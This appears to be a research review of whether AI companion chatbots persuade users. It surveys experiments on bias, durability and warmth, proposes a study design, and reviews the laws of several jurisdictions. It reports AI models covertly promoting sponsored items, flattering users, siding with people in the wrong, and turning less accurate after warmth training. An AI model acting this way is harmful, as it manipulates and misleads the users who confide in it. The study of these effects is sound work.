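Of the people who talked to a biased chatbot, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Those who noticed the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't, so noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. But Fisher and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

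A warning before the conversation may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers assigned people to different conditions before ChatGPT tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. Perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. People who already think a chatbot is partisan can discount its arguments as they hear them, which is harder once the arguments have become part of how they think about the subject.

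### An experiment in which people barely moved

Not every study finds that chatbots change opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had Americans debate everyday controversies for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that took the opposite side. Their opinions moved 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of a control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

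This conflicts less with the Science study than it seems to. The control group read a statement against their own view, so the experiment tested whether a debate is more persuasive than a text. The Science study also found that conversation was more persuasive than text, but only by about 3 points out of 100, which would be almost impossible to detect with fewer than 90 people in each group.

The chatbot was easier to persuade than the humans. By the end, its stated position had moved by 1.2 points on average, usually towards the user's. The users' ratings had moved by 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 in the control group, which had no debate. An operator who wanted a companion to promote an opinion would first have to stop it from shifting towards the user's.

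### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

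When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be in this group. Judgements of how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently. The paper describes the effect on moral judgements as growing over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so the data show only that the effect didn't fade.

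The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway. Someone who gives an act an unusually harsh 9 on Monday may well give it an 8 on Tuesday without talking to anybody. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this drift as the explanation for the changes. The acts' steady average of about 5.4 in the neutral conversations does not exclude it on its own, because that average combines high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out.

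The evidence that people didn't notice the influence is even weaker. The team infers this from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can like a chatbot and still realise that it is trying to change their mind.

### How long the effects last

The follow-ups in these experiments range from two weeks to ten months:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
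|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | all |
| US presidential candidates | at least a month | about a third |
| British policies (Science study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policies (AI against experts) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity | about 4.5 months | none detectable |

The figure for US candidates comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The last two rows come from the experiments that set AI against human experts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants could give a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI had originally raised donations by 21 pence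 per person.

These results suggest that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. If people lost 60% of the remaining change every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, rather than the 14% observed. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different people and models. Even so, a lasting shift of one or two points is notable for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, since most political messages have little effect.

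### Why the effects don't simply add up

These results cannot simply be multiplied by the number of conversations that someone has with a companion. If a chatbot moved a Trump voter by 3.9 points every week, the total after a year would be 203 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

A better calculation allows for fading. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of this is left a month later. A second, equally strong conversation at that point would bring the total to 14 points, and a third a month later would bring it to 15.6. With further monthly conversations, the total would level off at a little under 17 points, where each conversation would only replace what had faded since the last. More frequent conversations would raise this limit. Barnes had this sort of influence in mind when she wrote that a companion's effects needn't be permanent if the person keeps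 coming back.

The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. If people are moved by facts they haven't heard before, the chatbot will eventually run out of good ones. Those most open to the argument will also have changed their minds early. Jiang and colleagues found that even within single debates, people changed their position less and less often as the conversation continued.

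People might also become more resistant. In the e-book experiment, 14.6% noticed something even when the chatbot was hiding its aim. If each person had the same chance of noticing in every new session, more than half would have noticed after five. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who misses the bias once is likely to miss it again. Salvi and colleagues think repeated sessions could either build trust and strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical.

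There is a little evidence that influence accumulates. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a month-long study from 2025, people judged news stories with an AI's help, and their agreement with the AI during the conversations rose from a little over 20% to 28.5%. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of overreliance, but people may simply have learned that the AI was usually right.

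Other researchers can now look for such trends in Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues' *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of 3,080 conversations. 770 Italians discussed climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how much their opinion had changed. More than 2,600 people had registered, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to argue with a chatbot.

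Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments and aren't paid to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. A companion can get people's attention more easily because its users already come back to it in their free time. But they come for company, and if it keeps bringing up a political topic such as rail policy, they can change the subject or talk to somebody else.

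## Does a relationship make an AI more persuasive?

A chatbot can change people's opinions the first time they use it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small part of the change lasts for months. A user's bond with a companion matters for persuasion only if it adds to this effect. Few experiments have varied both how friendly a chatbot is and what it tries to persuade people to do, and the longest of these with published results lasted 30 days. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could provide another test, but its persuasion results are still unpublished.

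### An exercise coach called Laura

The 30-day experiment, published in 2005, is also the oldest. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard built Laura, an animated exercise adviser that talked to people on their home computers for about ten minutes a day. People mostly answered by picking phrases from a menu, because software at the time could not follow ordinary conversation.

Bickmore and Picard recruited 101 people who wanted to be more active and randomly divided them into three groups. One group had a friendly Laura, who made small talk, joked, sympathised and referred back to earlier conversations. Another had a businesslike Laura, who discussed exercise without any of this. The third group had no Laura, but recorded their exercise and received the same educational material as the others. The activity figures below are for the last nine days:

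| | Friendly Laura | Businesslike Laura | No Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for Laura (out of 7) | 5.2 | 4.6 | – |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 69% | 35% | – |
| Minutes of moderate activity a day | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Steps a day | 9,523 | 10,435 | 9,052 |

People with the friendly Laura also scored higher on a scale of liking and trust, and three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. But they did not exercise more than the others. They took about 900 fewer steps a day than people with the businesslike Laura. With some 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could also have missed a benefit of several hundred steps.

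A bigger problem with using this result as evidence about bonds is that people who had either version of Laura exercised no more than people who had none, so there was little persuasion for a friendly manner to strengthen. All three groups became more active during the month, perhaps because they wore pedometers and recorded their activity.

### Same arguments, different manner

Newer chatbots do persuade people, so they are better for testing whether friendliness makes a chatbot more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 British adults whether to approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget, and then an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it added praise and emojis for some people, explained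 the arguments in terms of their job or hobby for others, and did both or neither for the rest.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either friendliness or personal references alone made the assistant lower people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less, on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. These differences didn't detectably change what people decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

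The two seven-point losses are less certain than they look, because the changes in style also made the answers longer or easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues allowed for this, neither loss was statistically significant. A typical participant also finished the whole study in 12 minutes, which is too short for phrases like "Great question" to make anyone attached to a chatbot.

*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two larger experiments by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues. Nearly 3,700 Americans were given arguments against their own views on immigration or schools. One group read a single paragraph, a second read a version tailored to their age, party and other details, and a third debated with a chatbot for six turns. In the fourth group, the chatbot asked sympathetic questions meant to help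 people persuade themselves, a technique therapists call motivational interviewing. The team checked that the core arguments were the same in all four groups.

Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and no method worked better than the plain paragraph. Motivational interviewing, which most resembles how a sympathetic companion talks, was often the least effective. But in the large study of British adults published in Science, conversations were more persuasive than written messages. Both results could hold if conversation helps mainly by letting a chatbot present more facts, since Argyle's team kept the facts constant.

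People may also already feel attached to the character a chatbot plays. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, had Americans talk about sustainability for at least five minutes with a simulated Emma Watson, Greta Thunberg, beluga whale or unnamed woman, each with a face and a voice. All four led people to pick more sustainable products in a mock shop than a text chatbot did. Neither Watson nor Thunberg did significantly better than the unnamed woman. This suggests that fondness for a public figure added little, although some of the 576 participants presumably had no particular feelings about Watson.

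However, a small amount of evidence suggests that a friendly start may make a chatbot more persuasive, at least when someone else in the conversation is already agreeing with it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a topic with two chatbots, one that argued for a position and one that played a fellow listener. People changed their minds more when the second chatbot came to agree with the first, and most when an icebreaker chat had come before the argument.

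### Trust in the companion

Even if a friendly manner does little in one conversation, a bond that develops over months could increase a companion's influence in several ways, such as by making people trust it more and so believe what it tells them. But people can trust an adviser more without being more influenced by it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people imagined that they had behaved badly in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and the rest that an AI had. People trusted the writer more when told it was a person, but a reply that took their side affected their judgement of the conflict about equally in both cases.

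The kind of trust may also matter. In the flood experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent tended to be more persuaded, while people who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it tended to be less persuaded, once the analysis accounted for both. A bond seems more likely to produce the emotional kind. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots, for instance, left people more attached but did not seem more helpful. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after people had made their decisions, so they can't tell whether trust affected those decisions.

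Researchers could use Carrillo and colleagues' data from Italy to check whether people changed their minds more after their trust in language models had risen. Participants rated that trust before each of their four weekly conversations.

### Secrets that help with targeting

Users tell companions things an advertiser would otherwise be unlikely to learn. If a user has told her companion that she is afraid of ending up alone like her father, it could sell her a dating service or a retirement plan when she is most worried.

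People seem to disclose more the longer they use a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask an AI for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had neither. The number of personal details people shared rose in all three groups, and it rose fastest with the version that remembered. People shared an average of 3.3 details per conversation with that version and 3.0 with the version that had neither, a small difference that was not quite statistically significant.

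It is less clear that the details would help an operator persuade anyone. Personal information made no detectable difference in Argyle's experiments and seems to have backfired in the flood experiment when the tone was neutral. But those chatbots knew things like people's age, party or hobbies, which are not secrets. For good ethical reasons, these researchers did not test whether a chatbot can exploit someone's fears. The results therefore count against targeting people by profile, but provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade people by using what they confide in it.

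### Not wanting to disappoint it

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt obliged to look after their companions. Someone who feels this way might agree to a companion's suggestion because refusing would feel awkward, much as people buy raffle tickets from a colleague.

The experiment with Laura is a reasonable test of this, though Bickmore and Picard did not design it as one. Participants had to report their own exercise and step counts to Laura every day, so anyone who didn't want to let her down could have taken a longer walk or exaggerated. Yet people with the friendly Laura reported no more exercise than people with the businesslike one. Laura was an encouraging coach who did not sulk, however, and a companion that said it was hurt might get a different result. Even then, someone who agreed one evening to keep the peace may not have really changed their mind.

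### Hearing it every evening

A companion has many more chances to persuade than a canvasser does. In the DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, people said they felt closer to the AI and more inclined to take its advice as the week went on. Both increases happened even with the version that had no memory, so neither required the AI to know the user. But the researchers did not vary how close people felt to the AI, so we can't tell whether closeness made them more inclined to take its advice. People may just have learned from experience that the advice was sensible.

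Chatbots don't always need repeated conversations to change people's attitudes. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) studied 632 Americans, most of whom spent about four minutes with a chatbot that argued for letting people sell their kidneys. Averaged across the chatbot's four styles of argument, some of the change in attitude lasted 18 weeks, although only 350 people remained in the study by then.

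A bond may matter most because it keeps people coming back to the chatbot. A cold chatbot might benefit from repetition just as much as a friendly one if people listened to it every evening, but they would probably stop using it. Experiments that pay people to come back are badly suited to measuring this effect.

### Losing other advisers

An AI companion may gain influence if its user stops asking friends for advice, because friends can tell the user when the companion's advice is bad. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no AI.

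By the end, people with the agreeable AI were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points narrower than with the neutral AI on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70) but spent just as much time with other people. Friends whose advice seems less welcome may still have less influence.

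In the DeepMind study, people became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after talking to the version of the AI that remembered them or the one that knew nothing about them. This didn't happen with the version that had read their questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this version was so obviously a machine that nobody mistook it for a substitute friend. But every group talked to an AI, so comfort might have fallen over those five days without one.

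Other studies disagree about whether companions displace human relationships. In the 21-day trial of 183 people reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on human relationships compared with playing word games, and the games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship to less contact with people and lower well-being. A year is much closer to the timescale of a long-term relationship, but only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users whose friendships were already fading may have turned to a companion for that reason.

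### Influence that nobody intends

A companion can change what its user believes even if its operator only wanted it to be pleasant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations after rewriting the AI's replies in a warmer tone. They then tested the models on general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories.

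The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, but did not change significantly when the user mentioned feeling close to the model. Models trained to be cold showed no such general decline, so the warmth probably caused the errors, not the extra training.

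This combination is worrying because companion users often write when they are sad. But a model like this mostly reinforces what the user already believes, as Barnes expected commercial chatbots to do.

Agreement can still change how people behave. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault if the AI had disapproved, compared with 50% if it had taken their side.

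Flattery may not explain the whole gap, because these experiments had no neutral AI. Some of the gap could come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the three-week trial, compared flattery with neutrality in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, flattery had not made them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

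Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-like reply changed people's judgements no more than a machine-like one that said the same thing. So friendliness may affect people's beliefs mainly because friendly models agree too much, and a cold model that agreed as often might do as much harm. The 11 leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the writer of a Reddit post in 51% of cases where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

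Operators have little commercial reason to fix this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

### Why users might resist

A more reassuring view is that a companion is more like a character in a game than a trusted friend. Users know it isn't real, choose its personality and rewrite its replies. On this view, a bond could even make covert influence harder, because people who know a character well quickly notice when it behaves oddly, such as by suddenly recommending a bank. Users of Replika and ChatGPT did notice at once when updates changed their companions.

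People can be influenced by something they know is fiction, though. Nobody in the sustainability experiment can have believed they were talking to a whale, but the whale changed their choices about as much as the human characters did. In Sheen's study, stories were the only kind of argument whose effect was still detectable on its own after seven weeks.

Users' control over their companions is a better defence. Someone who writes a companion's opinions will mostly hear their own back. But this protects them from an operator's influence only on subjects they thought to write about, and few people would think to specify its views on banks.

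There are signs that people are suspicious of personalised chatbots early on. On the first day of the DeepMind study, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the plain one. By the fifth day this gap had roughly halved for the version with the questionnaire, but not clearly narrowed for the version that remembered. The version that remembered had nothing to remember on the first day, so its manner must have put people off, not what it knew. Yazan and colleagues likewise suspect that praise and personal references made their assistant look as if it was trying to persuade. But in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, more than half of the people whom the researchers had warned about sponsored books still chose one. These people had no earlier relationship with the chatbot. A user who catches a companion of two years selling things may feel betrayed and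 leave, or make excuses for it as people do for friends.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether a bond adds anything, researchers would have to separate it from a friendly manner and from simple familiarity. Four groups would be enough:

| | Known for three months | New |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm companion** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Plain assistant** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

For the first three months, groups 1 and 3 would talk to their chatbot every day about whatever they liked, and it would not try to persuade them of anything. Groups 2 and 4 would play word games for the same pay. All four groups would then talk to a chatbot for another three months, and it would sometimes argue for something. Both kinds of chatbot would have a memory, use the same model and make the same arguments equally often, so the warm one would differ only in its manner.

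The researchers would prepare perhaps 20 harmless subjects, such as cycle lanes, brands of tea and which of two charities does more good. For each participant, a computer would randomly choose ten subjects for the chatbot to argue about and the side it should take on each. The researchers would use the other ten to measure how much the participant's views drifted without persuasion. Each participant's score would be how far their views moved towards the chatbot's side on the first ten, minus how far they moved towards a randomly chosen side on the other ten.

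The bond adds something if the score in group 1 is higher than in both group 2, which has the warmth without the history, and group 3, which has the history without the warmth. If group 1 only matches group 2, a warm stranger would do just as well. If it only matches group 3, familiarity is enough. To detect a difference of δ points between two groups with 80% power, each needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

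people, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 20 points, detecting a three-point difference takes about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in all, plus enough extra to allow for dropouts. That is within reach, since Kirk and colleagues kept about 1,800 people for a month.

The researchers should record which tea people buy with their own money and which charity they give to, as well as their opinions, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the approaches that change opinions most are not the ones that get people to act. A separate survey company should ask the questions, so that nobody answers to please the companion, and should ask them again six and twelve months after the persuasion stops. It should also ask people which subjects they think the chatbot was promoting, to measure how much of the influence was covert. The study would need a separate sample of people who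 already have a companion, because Hwang and colleagues found that they carry their feelings over to a new chatbot.

The researchers would have to warn participants in advance that the chatbot might try to influence them, without naming the topic, get their consent, and tell them everything at the end. This warning might make participants more careful than ordinary users. The researchers should also exclude people in crisis and prevent the chatbot from using anyone's fears or secrets, so the experiment would not test that kind of targeting.

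Finally, the researchers should stop paying people to talk to the chatbots after the sixth month, but keep the chatbots running and continue the persuasion attempts for another three months. The plain assistant may be just as persuasive per conversation, but if most of its users leave and most of the companion's users stay, the companion will still have influenced more people.

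## Laws and rules on emotional influence by companion services

Governments have begun regulating AI companions before anyone has run an experiment like this. In the United States, the deaths of teenagers prompted much of this regulation. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are We Still Rational People?"; Xin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites suicides among young users and lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. These cases help explain why American laws on companions deal mostly with self-harm and reminding people that they are talking to a machine, and much less with what a companion sells.

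Suppose someone has talked to a companion every evening for a year. A tea company then starts paying the operator, and the companion begins to recommend that company's tea without mentioning the payment. Whether this covert influence is illegal depends on where the user lives, how old they are and whether the operator has checked their age.

| | In force | Who must comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
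| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Services that offer the Chinese public ongoing emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Warnings, suspension, fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Operators of the same chatbots, mainly if they allow children | Audits, public prosecutors, lawsuits by children or parents |
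| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | February 2025 | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | National authorities, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### China

China's draft measures, published on 27 December 2025, covered any AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. Five government agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

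The final version is narrower. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures cover only services with continuing emotional interaction, and exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. It is still unclear whether the measures apply when somebody confides in a work assistant for months.

Several articles are about attachment. Operators must not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also must not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get them addicted. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users how long they have been on it. Children are not allowed to have virtual partners or virtual relatives.

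When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. If regulators count a typed goodbye as a request to leave, this rule forbids most of the farewell tactics De Freitas and colleagues found, as well as XiaoIce's "But I am not sleepy yet."

The measures also address the later steps, in which someone steers a companion and the user's behaviour changes. Operators may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. This probably doesn't cover the tea purchase, because buying a decent tea at a normal price is reasonable, even if the user would otherwise have bought another brand. The purchase might be unreasonable if the companion claimed to be hurt and the user spent a month's wages on tea.

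The measures do not mention paid promotion. Operators may not give users' conversations to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it, so the tea company could not simply buy the chats. But the operator could read them itself and choose which users to approach.

Operators must assess their service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The required topics include how long people use the service and how it handles crises, but not sponsors. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the usual maximum at about $15,000, or double that if someone's life or health has been harmed. A large company would worry more about the regulators' power to suspend new registrations or close the service.

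### California and New York

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a bill on AI companions, and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes SB 243 as the narrower of the two. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children away from companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them.

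California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have a published procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a child, they must remind the child every three hours to take a break. The law firm ZwillGen reads the definition of a companion as covering any system capable of serving social or emotional needs, with some exceptions, such as customer service bots. Under this reading, the law would also cover the general assistants that most companion users rely on.

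SB 243 does not restrict what a companion chatbot recommends or who may pay for the recommendation. A companion could promote the tea to an adult user every evening without breaking this law.

New York's law has similar aims but defines AI companions more narrowly. It applies to AI that remembers earlier sessions, asks emotional questions without being prompted, and sustains a conversation about the user's personal life. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both when they start a conversation (though at most once a day) and every three hours after that.

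At best, these reminders address only attachment, and perhaps not very well, since some XiaoIce users knew it was a machine and grew attached to it anyway. In the tea example, the user had known for a year that the companion was a machine, and the New York reminder would not include the information they lacked.

California went much further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill builds on a ballot measure that OpenAI had worked on with the child-safety group Common Sense Media.

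The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains a long list of things that operators must take reasonable steps to prevent a companion from doing with a child. They include:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
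- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

By default, a companion must not remember a child's earlier conversations, and a child may use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment but memory made little difference. If children respond as the adults in the trial did, the rules on romance and claimed feelings may matter more than the rule on memory.

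SB 1119 is also the only one of these laws with detailed rules on advertising. If the tea drinker were 15, the operator would have to label the promotion as an advertisement. It could not target her using personal information from her chats, but it could use her age, approximate location and any interest in products she had expressed during the session. A labelled tea advertisement would be legal if she said she felt like a cup of tea, but the operator could not use the fact that she had once said tea reminds her of her late grandmother. Recommendations that a user explicitly requests are exempt from the limits on advertising within the chat, but it is unclear how this exemption applies when a sponsor has paid for the answer.

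Adults may get the same protection, because an operator that doesn't determine users' ages as the law requires must give everyone the protections meant for children, including the advertising rules.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards children. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless something delays the deletion, operators will have no legal duty during the first half of 2027 to remind children to take a break.

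### The European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems from manipulating adults or children in certain ways. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must lead the person to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

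A companion that hides its sponsorship by a tea company may well be deceptive, and the user may buy tea they would not otherwise have bought. Buying a packet of tea is not significant harm, but the same behaviour might be illegal if the sponsor sold risky loans.

A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act, mentions harms that accumulate over time. This could matter for a companion that gets someone to overspend a little every week for years. The recital also makes clear that the company need not have intended the harm, but it exempts ordinary advertising practices that comply with other laws.

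A second ban covers AI that exploits people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on the list, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as a social situation.

### Ordinary advertising law

None of the companion rules now in force clearly requires an operator to disclose who paid for a recommendation made to an adult, but older advertising laws generally do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects endorsers to disclose unexpected payments that might affect how much people trust the endorsement. Its guidance covers endorsers who only appear to be people, which would seem to include companions. EU law treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as a misleading omission if doing so is likely to affect what people buy. China's advertising law requires that consumers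 be able to recognise an advertisement as one.

So the operator should disclose the tea company's payment in all three places. Disclosure offers limited protection, because a "Sponsored" label made little measurable difference in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. A regulator also has to discover the payment before it can punish anyone for hiding it. The transcript alone would not show the payment, so investigators would need the operator's contracts and its instructions to the model.

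Political steering is harder to fit into advertising law. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If a party paid for a companion's remarks about a candidate, those rules could apply. But an operator's owner might instruct the companion to favor the candidate they prefer, without any payment. In the United States, a law against this would be difficult to defend in court because the Constitution protects free speech. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law prohibits it.

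### What operators promise about advertising

Companies that run general assistants have made different promises about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said they would be labelled, kept separate from the answers, and have no influence on what the answers said. It also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers or show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. Under this policy, the tea company could pay for a box beneath the companion's message but not for the message itself. OpenAI could still choose advertisements based on the topic of the conversation. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would have no advertisements or sponsored answers.

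Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI in most countries to help choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, though the company says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics. A user who mentions tea to the AI might later see a tea advertisement on Instagram. Because the AI did not recommend the tea, the user has less reason to feel that a friend has sold them something, but the advertiser still benefits from what the user confided.

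In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, which also offers companion characters. Of these plans, this one is closest to the tea example, although labelled suggestions would not be covert in the same way.

A company can change any of these policies. Breaking a public promise may count as deception under American law, but a company can usually avoid this by announcing a new policy before acting on it.

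### The FTC's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The FTC can demand this information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Its main concern was children and teenagers.

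The companies' answers could settle questions that outside researchers can only guess at, such as whether anyone instructed a companion to plead with departing users. The FTC does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. Its similar study of social media companies took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024.

### The sale of Character.AI

One of the seven companies may soon sell its chatbot. Character.AI's parent filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company said that it would wind down the platform unless it found a suitable buyer. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction. Dent (2026) calls the bidder a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's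 left of its brand*. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

The company values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) lists $24.7 million in cash and 21 million user accounts. That is about $1.18 in cash per account, though the price also includes the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney is paying another $20 million for some legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

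The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says it is transferring the information so that people can continue their conversations. This would benefit users who are attached to their characters, but it would also give the buyer a record of what they have told those characters and control over what the characters say next. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans to use either to influence users, and it has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards.

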